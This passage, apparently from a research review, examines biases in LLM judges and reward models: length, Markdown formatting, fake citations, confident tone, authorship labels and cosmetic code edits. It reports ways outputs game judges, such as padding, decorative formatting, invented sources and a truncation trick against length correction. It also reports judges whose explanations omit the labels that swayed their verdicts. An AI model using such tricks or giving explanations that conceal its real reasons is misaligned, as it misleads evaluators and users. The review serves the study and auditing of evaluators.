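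That longer prompt also moved Claude and GPT-4o from slightly negative scores to positive ones, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers depended on the prompt. The prompt's rubric has five criteria, including completeness and reasoning depth, and a judge might reasonably decide that an elaborated answer does better on both. But the rubric cannot fully explain the change, because a prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning had already raised GPT-4o's score to +0.26 and Claude's to +0.06. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts lead judges to treat the longer answer as more thorough.

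On the 25 truncated pairs, where the full answers averaged 485 words and the cut ones 182, the judges preferred the full answer in 88% to 100% of cases. This does not support Soumik's conclusion that the preferences on padded pairs cannot come from length alone, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100%. So would a judge that always chose slot A, where Soumik appears to have put the full answers.

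### When the longer answer is wrong

Padded pairs show whether length breaks ties. Testing whether length can override a guideline requires pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Yin and colleagues used 500 such pairs and told the judge to pick the factually correct output. With their standard prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose the longer, wrong answer in 25 pairs (5.0%), Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 (6.0%) and Gemma 4 26B in 118 (23.6%).

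Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) built the pairs for an earlier study, *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They first paired the reference solution, including its working, with a wrong solution by a small model, Gemma-2B. The correct solutions averaged 103 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the wrong ones 139, so length was not much of a clue. They then cut the correct solution down to its final answer, about two tokens long, so the judge had to choose between a correct number without working and a much longer wrong solution.

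This makes the test as much about missing reasoning as about length. A person marking homework might also distrust a number with no working, although a guideline that asks only for the correct output gives no reason to penalise it. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right on only 22.6% of the mathematics pairs, but on 71.2% of a set of factual questions in which the wrong answer was also longer, which suggests that the missing working matters a great deal. The two sets may also differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure the effect of the working alone.

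Yang and colleagues also tested eight judges from 2024 on the original pairs and found that 31.3% of verdicts were right on those pairs but wrong once the working was removed. Combined with their other figures, this implies that average accuracy fell from roughly 84% to 54%. Not knowing the right answer therefore explains only some of the errors. On the stripped pairs, GPT-4o scored 71.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.0%, Llama 3.1 405B 61.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 20.2%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so Llama 3.1 8B was systematically choosing the long wrong answers.

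The newer judges do much better on these problems, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are less biased toward long answers. A judge that solves the problem with its built-in reasoning is unlikely to favor a wrong solution just for its length. On questions a judge cannot solve, length may still influence its verdict more than these scores suggest.

### Correlations near zero in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with values between 0.0004 and 0.0103 for all 21 judges. They infer that judges have become much less sensitive to length over two generations of models, and recommend that people who validate judges stop emphasizing it. They limit the claim to the one pairwise prompt they used, and note that allowing judges to reason could change the results.

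The disagreement with Soumik is larger than the different measures suggest. If a judge never calls a tie and the longer answer is in each slot equally often, b equals the correlation between which answer is longer and which answer wins. Llama's +0.44 on padded pairs would then be directly comparable to its 0.0011 on MT-Bench. Some of the drop is expected because MT-Bench answers differ in quality, which should decide many of the verdicts. But longer unpadded answers are usually better, so even a judge with no preference for length should show some positive correlation. A value near zero would require something to offset that correlation, such as weak models that write long, unfocused answers.

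The values are also closer to zero than would normally happen by chance. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically score about 0.02 above or below zero, because the standard error of a zero correlation is roughly 1/√2391. Counting the two orders as separate observations lowers this to about 0.014. Similar scores are less surprising because the judges graded the same pairs and often agreed, but their disagreements alone should have spread the values more widely.

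The method of calculation may be responsible. Norman and colleagues define the length difference as the length of A minus the length of B, and they show every pair in both orders, but they do not spell out how they code the verdict after a swap. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y and wins in both orders. The coding then makes all the difference:

| Order | Length of slot A minus slot B | Verdict coded by winning slot | Verdict coded by winning answer |
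|---|---|---|---|
| X first | +100 | +1 (A wins) | +1 (X wins) |
| Y first | −100 | −1 (B wins) | +1 (X wins) |

If length and verdict are both coded by slot, a preference for longer answers produces a positive correlation. If length is coded by slot but the verdict is coded by answer, the two rows for each pair cancel whenever the judge's verdict is consistent, and only pairs on which the judge flipped can move the correlation away from zero. Judges with a strong preference for longer answers would then score near zero. It is a guess that this mistake occurred, but recomputing the correlations from the raw verdicts would show whether it did.

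Human votes give another reason to doubt that the judges' correlation with length is near zero. The judges matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs that people had not called a tie. Suppose, for illustration, that the human votes had a correlation of 0.20 with length. A judge that agreed with 85% of them would have a correlation of about 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70 with the votes, and so of about 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 with length, if its disagreements were unrelated to length. To end up near zero, each of the 21 judges would have to disagree with people in a way that almost exactly cancelled the human preference for length. The result would be less strange if human votes on MT-Bench were unrelated to length, which is possible, but *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that people shared the judges' preference for long answers on the data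 behind its own benchmark.

The correlations are therefore weak grounds for dropping the check on length. Soumik's padded pairs are a better test of length itself, but they are few and cover only models released in 2024 and 2025. The mathematics pairs give the clearest evidence on the newest judges and suggest that strong judges seldom choose a longer wrong answer over a shorter correct one when they can work out the answer.

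### Length-controlled win rates

An evaluator who cannot change the judge can still correct its ranking. The AlpacaEval benchmark compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The benchmark randomised the order of the answers from the start but did not correct for their length.

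Dubois and colleagues showed how easily length could raise a model's score. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when told to answer in as much detail as possible. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, which moved it on the leaderboard from just below an older version of GPT-4 (15.8% with its ordinary answers) to well above it. Better answers may account for part of this gain.

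To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), as in the model of a verdict in the first section, and θₘ − θ_b is the overall difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the regression weight on length. Because tanh flattens out towards 1 and −1, each further increase in length matters less. In the last term, γₓ is how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

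The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length. Then d = 0, tanh(0) = 0, and the length term disappears:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

An invented benchmark with two instructions shows the effect. The model is slightly weaker than the baseline but writes longer answers, and φ is 1.

| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 |
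|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Instruction term | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Length difference, in standard deviations | 1 | 2 |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.96 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Predicted chance at equal length | 0.48 | 0.33 |

The ordinary win rate is the average of 0.66 and 0.57, or about 61%. At equal length it is about 40%, so a model that seemed better than the baseline now seems worse. Doubling the length difference adds only 0.20 to the length term, because tanh is already close to its limit.

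The formula keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if one model scores 40% against a second, the second scores 60% against the first. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models together, and then fit the other terms separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore does not change the scores of models already on the leaderboard.

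The correction greatly reduced the effect of the prompts. The baseline model now scored 41.9% when asked to be concise and 51.6% when asked to be detailed. The older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM, an open model with answers about a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 33.2% to 29.7% and lost eight places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This increase is just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may themselves respond to surface features. Other researchers have adopted the measure. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, uses it to compare methods of training models on preference data.

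### The risk of removing earned credit

The correction assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues state is a simplification. The assumption suits a guideline that gives no credit for extra words in themselves, but it fits less well with one that rewards depth and detail, because models often provide them by writing more.

Since the regression does not measure completeness, φ can absorb the effect of completeness on the judge's choices. If a model wrote more on questions where it had more to contribute, and won those comparisons for that reason, the correction will remove credit that the model earned. Conversely, a model that rambles when it does not know the answer will lose more often when its answers are long, which gives it a negative φ. If its answers are longer than the baseline's on average, the correction will raise its score, as if the judge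 had penalized it for length rather than for errors.

If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, its values of tanh(d/s) will all be close to 1, and the regression can barely distinguish the effect of length from the strength of the model. Dubois and colleagues also add a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute the result to the model's strength when the data can't separate the two. Such a model could therefore keep much of the advantage that the correction is supposed to remove.

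Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to stop a trick that exploits the length correction. Someone could cut all of a model's answers to a few characters except the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to the short answers' length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When they tried this with GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. The length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the penalty reduced the trick's effect but did not eliminate it.

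Simpler corrections did worse overall. One averages a model's win rate over two groups of instructions, those where its answer was longer than the baseline's and those where it was shorter. Under this method, the truncation trick raised the score by 40.8 percentage points, compared with 8.5 under the regression. Another method, dividing the win rate by a function of the length difference, limited the gain to 3.6 points, but the resulting score changed more when models were asked for concise or detailed answers, and it matched the Chatbot Arena ranking slightly less well.

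All of these methods correct a model's average score but don't change the individual verdicts. A developer who trains a model on those verdicts would still reward length wherever the judge does, unless the training procedure corrects for it separately.

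## Preference for formatted answers

Long answers often contain more headings, lists and bold type than short ones, so a judge that seems to reward length may partly be rewarding formatting. Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because an editor can remove bold type without changing any of the facts, while almost any change in length also changes the content.

### How auditors vary the formatting

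Chat assistants often write in Markdown. A chat window displays Markdown's pound signs, hyphens and double asterisks as headings, lists and bold type, but a judge receives them as characters in the text.

Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the same content twice, once in Markdown and once in plain prose. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, made 200 pairs for each formatting pattern, such as bold type, lists or emojis, by taking answers that already contained the pattern and removing only that. Their bold pairs probably isolate the effect of formatting best, because deleting bold type leaves every word in place. Removing a link takes away something the reader could have clicked on, and turning a list into prose may require connecting words that make the passage read better or worse.

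Yin and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to add textbook-style formatting to wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and to reduce the right ones to plain text. Their formatting prompt included an instruction not to change any numbers or fix any mistakes.

*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, has three versions of each right and wrong answer: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed in Markdown. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per question. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, the "hard" score comes from the three comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Only one of those three, a detailed plain-text right answer against a detailed Markdown wrong answer, tests formatting by itself, because the answers in the other two differ in length.

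### Answers with the same content

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in 75.75%, counting a tie as half a win. On Soumik's signed scale, these figures correspond to b = +0.79 and b = +0.52.

Soumik's own results cover five later judges. The table gives b for his 50 questions and for each topic, averaged over both orders. A positive b means the judge prefers Markdown.

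| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
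| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

A judge that scores +0.76 with no ties chooses the Markdown version 88% of the time. On the ten mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in all 20 comparisons. GPT-4o leaned towards prose in creative writing and towards Markdown in factual answers, so its overall score is nearly neutral. With 50 questions, the margin of error on an overall score is at most about ±0.28, so chance could explain GPT-4o's +0.10 but not the other four scores. The scores for individual topics are much less certain.

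These preferences are larger than the same judges' preferences for length under the same prompt, except in Llama, which scored +0.44 for length.

The pairs are synthetic, a single author designed the test, and the model that wrote the pairs is also one of the judges. The test counts only a tie as unbiased, so a judge that prefers numbered steps in a set of instructions is scored as biased even if the steps help. Soumik argues that the preference is a bias, citing two human annotators who chose Markdown in only 57% of their verdicts on 30 of the pairs. Elsewhere he acknowledges that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions.

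Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to +0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's to +0.49. When Soumik combined the reasoning with a rubric and had the models judge each pair in both orders, the scores rose again to +0.74 and +0.73. The rubric's five criteria include clarity, which could easily lead a judge to reward headings, but Soumik did not test this explanation.

The preference may come from training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data from which they had deleted all examples with bold type or lists. It preferred the list version in 51% of pairs and the bold version in 57.5%. After they added a small set of examples that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure for lists rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold type raised the figure for bold to 88%. They then used the reward models to train a chat model that already tended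 to use bold type and lists, and it used both more. This happened even with the reward model that had a slight preference for bold type, so a preference that only decides between otherwise equal answers can still change how a model writes.

### Wrong answers with better formatting

In an example from Yin and colleagues, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the task is to find how many fruits he has. The plain answer correctly calculates 290 pears and 490 fruits. The formatted answer defines its variables, typesets each step and boxes a total of 290, because it wrongly counts only 90 pears.

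The judges were told to pick the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 97.6% of 500 such pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. Formatting could therefore have caused at most 12, 24 and 44 errors, respectively.

Together with Soumik's results, this suggests that formatting often decides between equally good answers but seldom makes a judge prefer an answer with an error it can check. A single fixed preference could produce both results. In the logistic model from the first section, a judge that chooses the formatted version of equal answers 88% of the time gives formatting a weight of about 2. If the judge is almost sure which solution is right, and correctness has a weight of 6, the plain correct answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4)) = 0.98. If correctness has a weight of only 2 because the judge is unsure, formatting cancels it out and the formatted wrong answer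 wins half the time.

The two audits are hard to compare directly because they have no judges in common. Yin and colleagues also used newer models and a stricter prompt, either of which might have reduced the effect of formatting. They caution that their results may not carry over to creative writing or open-ended conversation, where a judge cannot check an answer by calculation.

### Less checkable questions

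Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, provide some evidence beyond mathematics. They started from pairs of answers to user instructions for which people had recorded a preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Their measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (verdicts that were right before the edit and wrong after it) / (verdicts that were right before the edit)

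The rate was 12.2% for Kimi K2, 13.7% for o4-mini, 17.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 22.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was higher, between 35.9% and 61.9%, for four smaller models trained specifically as judges.

Some of these changes are random. When the same procedure added specific figures and technical terms to the worse answer instead, it flipped 1.7% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 5.6% of o4-mini's. If those figures approximate the rate of random changes, chance explains little of Claude's 22.1% but perhaps two fifths of o4-mini's 13.7%.

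Whether the remaining flips show formatting overriding quality depends on the human labels. If the annotators preferred an answer partly for its layout, removing the layout removed one of their reasons, and the other answer may no longer be worse. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human label after the edit, which left 304 of 500 pairs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for Markdown of all Soumik's judges, so the filter probably also removed pairs in which formatting had overridden quality, making the other judges look more consistent than they are.

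Reward models show a similar pattern. On *RM-Bench*, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models of 2024, picked the right answer in 46.6% of the hard comparisons, slightly worse than a coin toss. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a model that judges by content should do well on both easy and hard comparisons, while one that relies on length or Markdown will do well only on the easy ones. Newer models do better. Zhou and colleagues measured a bias sensitivity rate for formatting of 46.8% in a later version of the same Skywork model, but 20.4% and 22.2% in two models from the series that replaced it. They attribute the improvement to larger and better-filtered training data.

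None of this settles how often current prompted judges prefer the worse answer to an open-ended question because of its formatting. A convincing test would pair a sound answer with one that has a deliberate flaw readers can agree on, such as travel advice that ignores the stated budget or a summary that leaves out the main finding. Several people would first read both answers in plain text and confirm which is worse. The judge would then compare the two in all four combinations of plain and formatted text, in both orders and more than once. Comparing the results across combinations would show how many errors formatting adds to those the judge makes anyway. Varying the seriousness of the flaw would show how large a gap in quality formatting can overcome.

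### Names, comments and unused functions in code

Code allows a similar test, because an editor can change how a program looks without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 programming contest problems in each of five languages, each with one correct and one incorrect program. Judges saw one program at a time and decided whether it did what the task described. The table shows how often two judges accepted Python programs as correct. The judges are from 2024, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

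| Edit | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Comment naming an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Comment naming a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Comments misdescribing the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |
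| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |

Most of the edits made a judge either more lenient or more severe towards correct and incorrect programs alike. GPT-4o's largest drop in accuracy was 26.7 percentage points, on correct Java programs with misleading comments.

The oddest result is that both judges accepted more programs when the variable names were random. This preference is hard to defend as a concern for readability, since random names make a program harder for a person to follow. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the effect began with two-letter names and grew with name length, while single-letter names made the judge slightly stricter.

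Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages. Adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate for wrong Python programs from 36.5% to 53.4%, but it also made the programs more than five times as long, so length may be the cause. Moon and colleagues did not vary indentation or whitespace, so their results cannot show whether code layout matters.

These results are consistent with the idea that surface features seldom override an error that the particular judge can check. A contest program either solves the problem or doesn't, but GPT-4o often could not find the error, and it accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs before anybody edited them. That left room for other features to influence its verdict.

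Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving a verdict. This reduced the average shift caused by the edits from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points on wrong programs and from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones, but it also lowered accuracy on unedited programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. Cues outside the code can also bias a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) changed only the judge's prompt, and adding a distraction to it cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test generation from 77.5% to 62.5%.

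### When formatting is a fair criterion

Formatting makes some answers better. Someone installing software needs commands that are easy to copy, and numbered steps help them keep their place. A table is usually the quickest way to compare five phones on price and battery life. The same formatting would spoil a short story or a letter of condolence. Soumik's topic scores roughly follow this division, but they can't show whether a judge prefers Markdown because it helps with a particular question or just because the question is technical.

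Credit for formatting should also depend on where the reader will see the answer. Markdown is useful in a chat window that displays it properly and clutters a text message that doesn't. A judge has no way to know which applies unless the guideline specifies it. A guideline for a chat assistant could put the criterion like this:

> Decide first which answer is more accurate and complete. If they are equal, prefer the one that is easier to use in a chat window that displays Markdown. Give credit for numbered steps in instructions, tables in comparisons and code blocks around code. Give no credit for headings, bold type or equations that only make an answer look more professional.

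This guideline makes useful formatting a written tie-breaker, but a judge that chooses a less accurate answer for its formatting still violates it. An auditor could no longer treat a tie as the right verdict on every pair with equal content. The test would need some pairs in which the formatting helps the reader and others in which it is decoration, and a judge that follows the guideline should reward formatting only when it helps.

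A developer who wants more control can ask for separate scores and calculate the verdict from them, which fixes the weight of formatting in advance. Some evidence supports this approach. Zhang and colleagues found weaker preferences for formatting in UltraFeedback than in datasets that recorded only an overall preference. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, and the average determined the label. However, the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the separate scores may not be the reason. Soumik's rubric would not provide this control, because his judges can consult their own scores but do not have to follow them.

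For a task such as marking mathematics, the guideline can exclude formatting entirely. Yin and colleagues warn the judge to "Judge the MATH, not the presentation". Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, which does not rely on the judge to follow an instruction. Conversion suits tasks where only correctness counts. On other tasks, it would also remove tables and numbered steps that readers need, and a model would get no credit for organising its answer well.

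## Preference for citations, credentials and confident tone

Citations, credentials and a confident tone can make an answer look trustworthy without changing what it claims. Suppose somebody asks whether bats are blind, and an answer says that they can see. The answer could cite a zoology journal or begin with "It is beyond dispute that", or a note in the judge's prompt could say that a zoologist wrote it. The model being graded controls the citation and the confident wording because they are part of its answer. The note about the author usually comes from whoever builds the prompt, who can leave it out.

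### When a citation deserves credit

A real, relevant citation lets readers check a claim and shows that somebody has studied the question, so a judge told to grade for accuracy or helpfulness can fairly reward it. An invented citation doesn't support the claim and wastes the time of anyone who looks for it. It also adds a false statement, so a judge grading for accuracy should prefer the same answer without it.

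Judging a citation means determining whether the source exists, supports the claim and is reliable. A model that can't look up sources may recognise a famous paper, but it has little information about one that is obscure or appeared after its training. Invented references combine a plausible surname, a recent year and a well-known university, so they look much like real ones.

A judge can reasonably give some credit to an unchecked citation. If correct answers carry citations twice as often as wrong ones, a judge that is otherwise undecided should become 67% confident in an answer with a citation. Citations stop being useful evidence once models learn that adding them wins comparisons, because models will then add them to wrong answers too.

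### Tests with invented citations

Ye and colleagues credit an early test, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), with showing that fabricated citations can disrupt a judge's accuracy. In their own 2024 audit, they used GPT-4 to add invented sources to answers in 150 preference pairs. The table shows how often each judge kept its verdict after this edit, and how often it did so when given the same input again.

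| Judge | Same verdict, input repeated | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With so few pairs, chance could explain the differences for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Fake web addresses affected all six judges less than fake books or quotations did. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because addresses are short and familiar. Unlike an address, a fake quotation also adds words that seem to support the claim.

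The best evidence on current judges comes from Yin and colleagues. They took 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had Llama 3.3 70B add one or two fake citations and some academic jargon to each wrong answer. To test confidence separately, they had it rewrite wrong answers to sound completely certain, without sources. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer under the standard prompt.

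| Judge | Wrong answer has fake citations | Wrong answer sounds certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% (106 errors) | 99.0% (5 errors) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% (144 errors) | 92.4% (38 errors) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% (245 errors) | 92.8% (36 errors) |

Gemma did no better than guessing, which would score 50%. All three judges scored lower on fake citations than on any of the other six biases in the audit.

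The judges may have made some of these errors because they didn't know the right answer, which can't be ruled out without a score for the same questions with the citations removed. The confidence test suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main cause, since its questions come from the same source and Claude got only 1% of them wrong. The comparison is imperfect, though, because phrases such as "It is an indisputable fact" may have made the judges suspicious. Adding a warning about authority to the prompt also corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, but a judge could get the same result by always avoiding the answer with the citation.

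The changes to the correct answers may also have lowered the judges' accuracy. One of these answers correctly denies a link between the MMR vaccine and autism but then adds "not totally sure though", which could push a judge toward the rival answer as much as the rival's citation does.

Adding a citation can change what an answer claims. The vaccine question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper confirmed. The answer marked as wrong says that Wakefield documented a link between vaccination and autism in 1998. The paper was fraudulent, and the journal later retracted it. But the answer is close to what the paper claimed, so a judge might choose it for addressing the question more directly. In the phone-charging example from the first section, a judge can use general knowledge to reject the claim that overcharged phones die, but it can't rule out that "Sokolov et al." published a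 paper claiming this.

### Confident wording

A guideline can reasonably reward confidence when the evidence supports it. Someone who asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia needs a firm no, and a hedged answer would be worse even if it were technically correct. A judge therefore has to assess the claim before the tone.

The judges tested by Yin and colleagues mostly discounted confident wording on factual questions. Such wording can account for at most the 5, 38 and 36 errors in the table. The test used heavy-handed phrases such as "beyond any reasonable question", and ordinary assertiveness might be harder to discount. The test also doesn't show whether tone sways judges when answers are equally good, because the confident answer was always wrong. Testing that would require confident and hesitant versions of the same correct answer.

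### Labels in *The Silent Judge*

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested labels unrelated to who actually wrote the answers. The study used 100 pairs of human-written explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions and answers, and 100 pairs of human-written short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were prompted to consider correctness and clarity when judging the explanations.

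After the two answers, the prompt included a sentence labelling each one, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." Other labels attributed an answer to a human author, a large language model or an unknown source, or dated it to 1950 or 2025. Marioriyad and colleagues then swapped the labels but left the answers in place, so that a preference for one position would cancel out.

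GPT-4o, for example, chose the first explanation in 62 of 100 pairs when labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source. When the labels were swapped, it chose the first explanation in 44 pairs, a shift of 18 percentage points. The table shows the shift towards the first label named in each row.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
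|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Marioriyad and colleagues describe these figures as the share of verdicts that flipped, but the figures are net changes, so more verdicts may have flipped than they show. A shift of 18 could mean that 18 verdicts moved towards the expert label, or that 25 moved towards it and 7 moved away.

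The paper concludes that judges rank answers labeled as coming from experts highest, followed by those labeled as coming from humans, language models and unknown sources. The evidence for some of this ranking is weak. The paper doesn't compare the expert label directly with the human one, and a shift of five pairs or fewer could easily be chance. Without results for unlabeled answers, it is also impossible to tell whether the human label helped an answer or the language-model label hurt it.

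Giving some weight to the expert label could be justified for factual explanations, since experts are more often right. The shifts of 16 and 22 points on stories are harder to justify, because changing the label doesn't change a story's quality.

### What the judges' explanations leave out

The prompt also required a brief reason for each choice. None of the reasons mentioned a label in any condition. The judges instead credited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

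Even an honest judge would not always mention the label, because the label would not always affect the verdict. But if swapping two labels reverses a verdict, the label must have decided at least one of the two judgments. GPT-4o's shift of 18 pairs therefore implies that the expert or unknown label decided at least 18 of 200 verdicts. An honest judge would have mentioned the label in at least 9% of its explanations, but GPT-4o never did. The format may be partly responsible, since GPT-4o had to choose first and then explain why that response was better. A judge that reasoned at length before choosing might mention the labels more often.

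In a follow-up with six judges, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's results for source and date are almost identical in the two papers, which suggests that they share some of the same runs. The new judges show that explanations can be misleading in both directions:

| Judge and material | Label | Explanations that mention it | Net shift in verdicts (points) |
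|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 0% | 71 |
| Gemma 3 27B, stories | Human or language model | 1.5% | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated | 13% | 74 |
| Qwen3-235B, explanations | 2025 or 1950 | 57% | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, explanations | Black or white author | 46% | 3 |

An auditor who read only the explanations would miss Claude 3 Haiku's strong preference for recent stories and might attribute to Qwen an ethnic bias that hardly appears in its verdicts. Qwen also often mentioned the date while still favouring the newer answer, so mentioning a cue did not stop it from influencing the verdict.

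Explanations are still useful for finding cues to investigate. If the author's education keeps appearing in a judge's explanations, an auditor has good reason to swap the education labels and check whether the verdicts change. But a judge may be biased even if its explanations never mention these labels, and instructing it not to mention them could make its explanations look fairer without changing any verdicts.

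### Labels on code

In their 2026 audit of code judges, Zhao and colleagues attached notes to pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. One note said the first program followed a standard expert handbook. Others said it came from "the well-known model 'AlphaCode2'" or that its author communicated in a confident tone. A contrasting note described the second program as unconventional, anonymous or hesitant.

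Two small Qwen models served as judges, with the correct program placed in each position in turn. Averaging the two sets of results on code generation separates a judge's attraction to the note from its ability to recognise correct code.

| Note on the first program | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chooses it | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B accuracy | Qwen3-4B chooses it | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 52.6% | 46.0% | 71.5% |
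| Well-known model | 63.7% | 52.4% | 47.2% | 72.9% |
| Expert handbook | 77.1% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Confident tone | 92.1% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 71.6% |

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B could barely tell correct programs from incorrect ones, and a note about tone almost completely determined its choices. Qwen3-4B was much better at recognising correct code and much less affected by the notes. This fits the pattern for formatting, where a cue has more influence when a judge can't find the error itself. However, Qwen3-4B's figures are less reliable because it apparently gave a usable verdict less than half the time.

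Zhao and colleagues tested a larger GPT judge only with the note on the correct answer. The handbook note raised its accuracy on code generation from 80.0% to 84.2%, but lowered it from 77.5% to 69.3% on choosing the correct unit test. Crediting the correct unit test to AlphaCode2 lowered accuracy further, to 62.5%, so a credential can evidently count against an answer. The paper's introduction attributes the 62.5% to a distracting note, but the results table gives 61.0% for that note.

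### Authorship labels in newer judges

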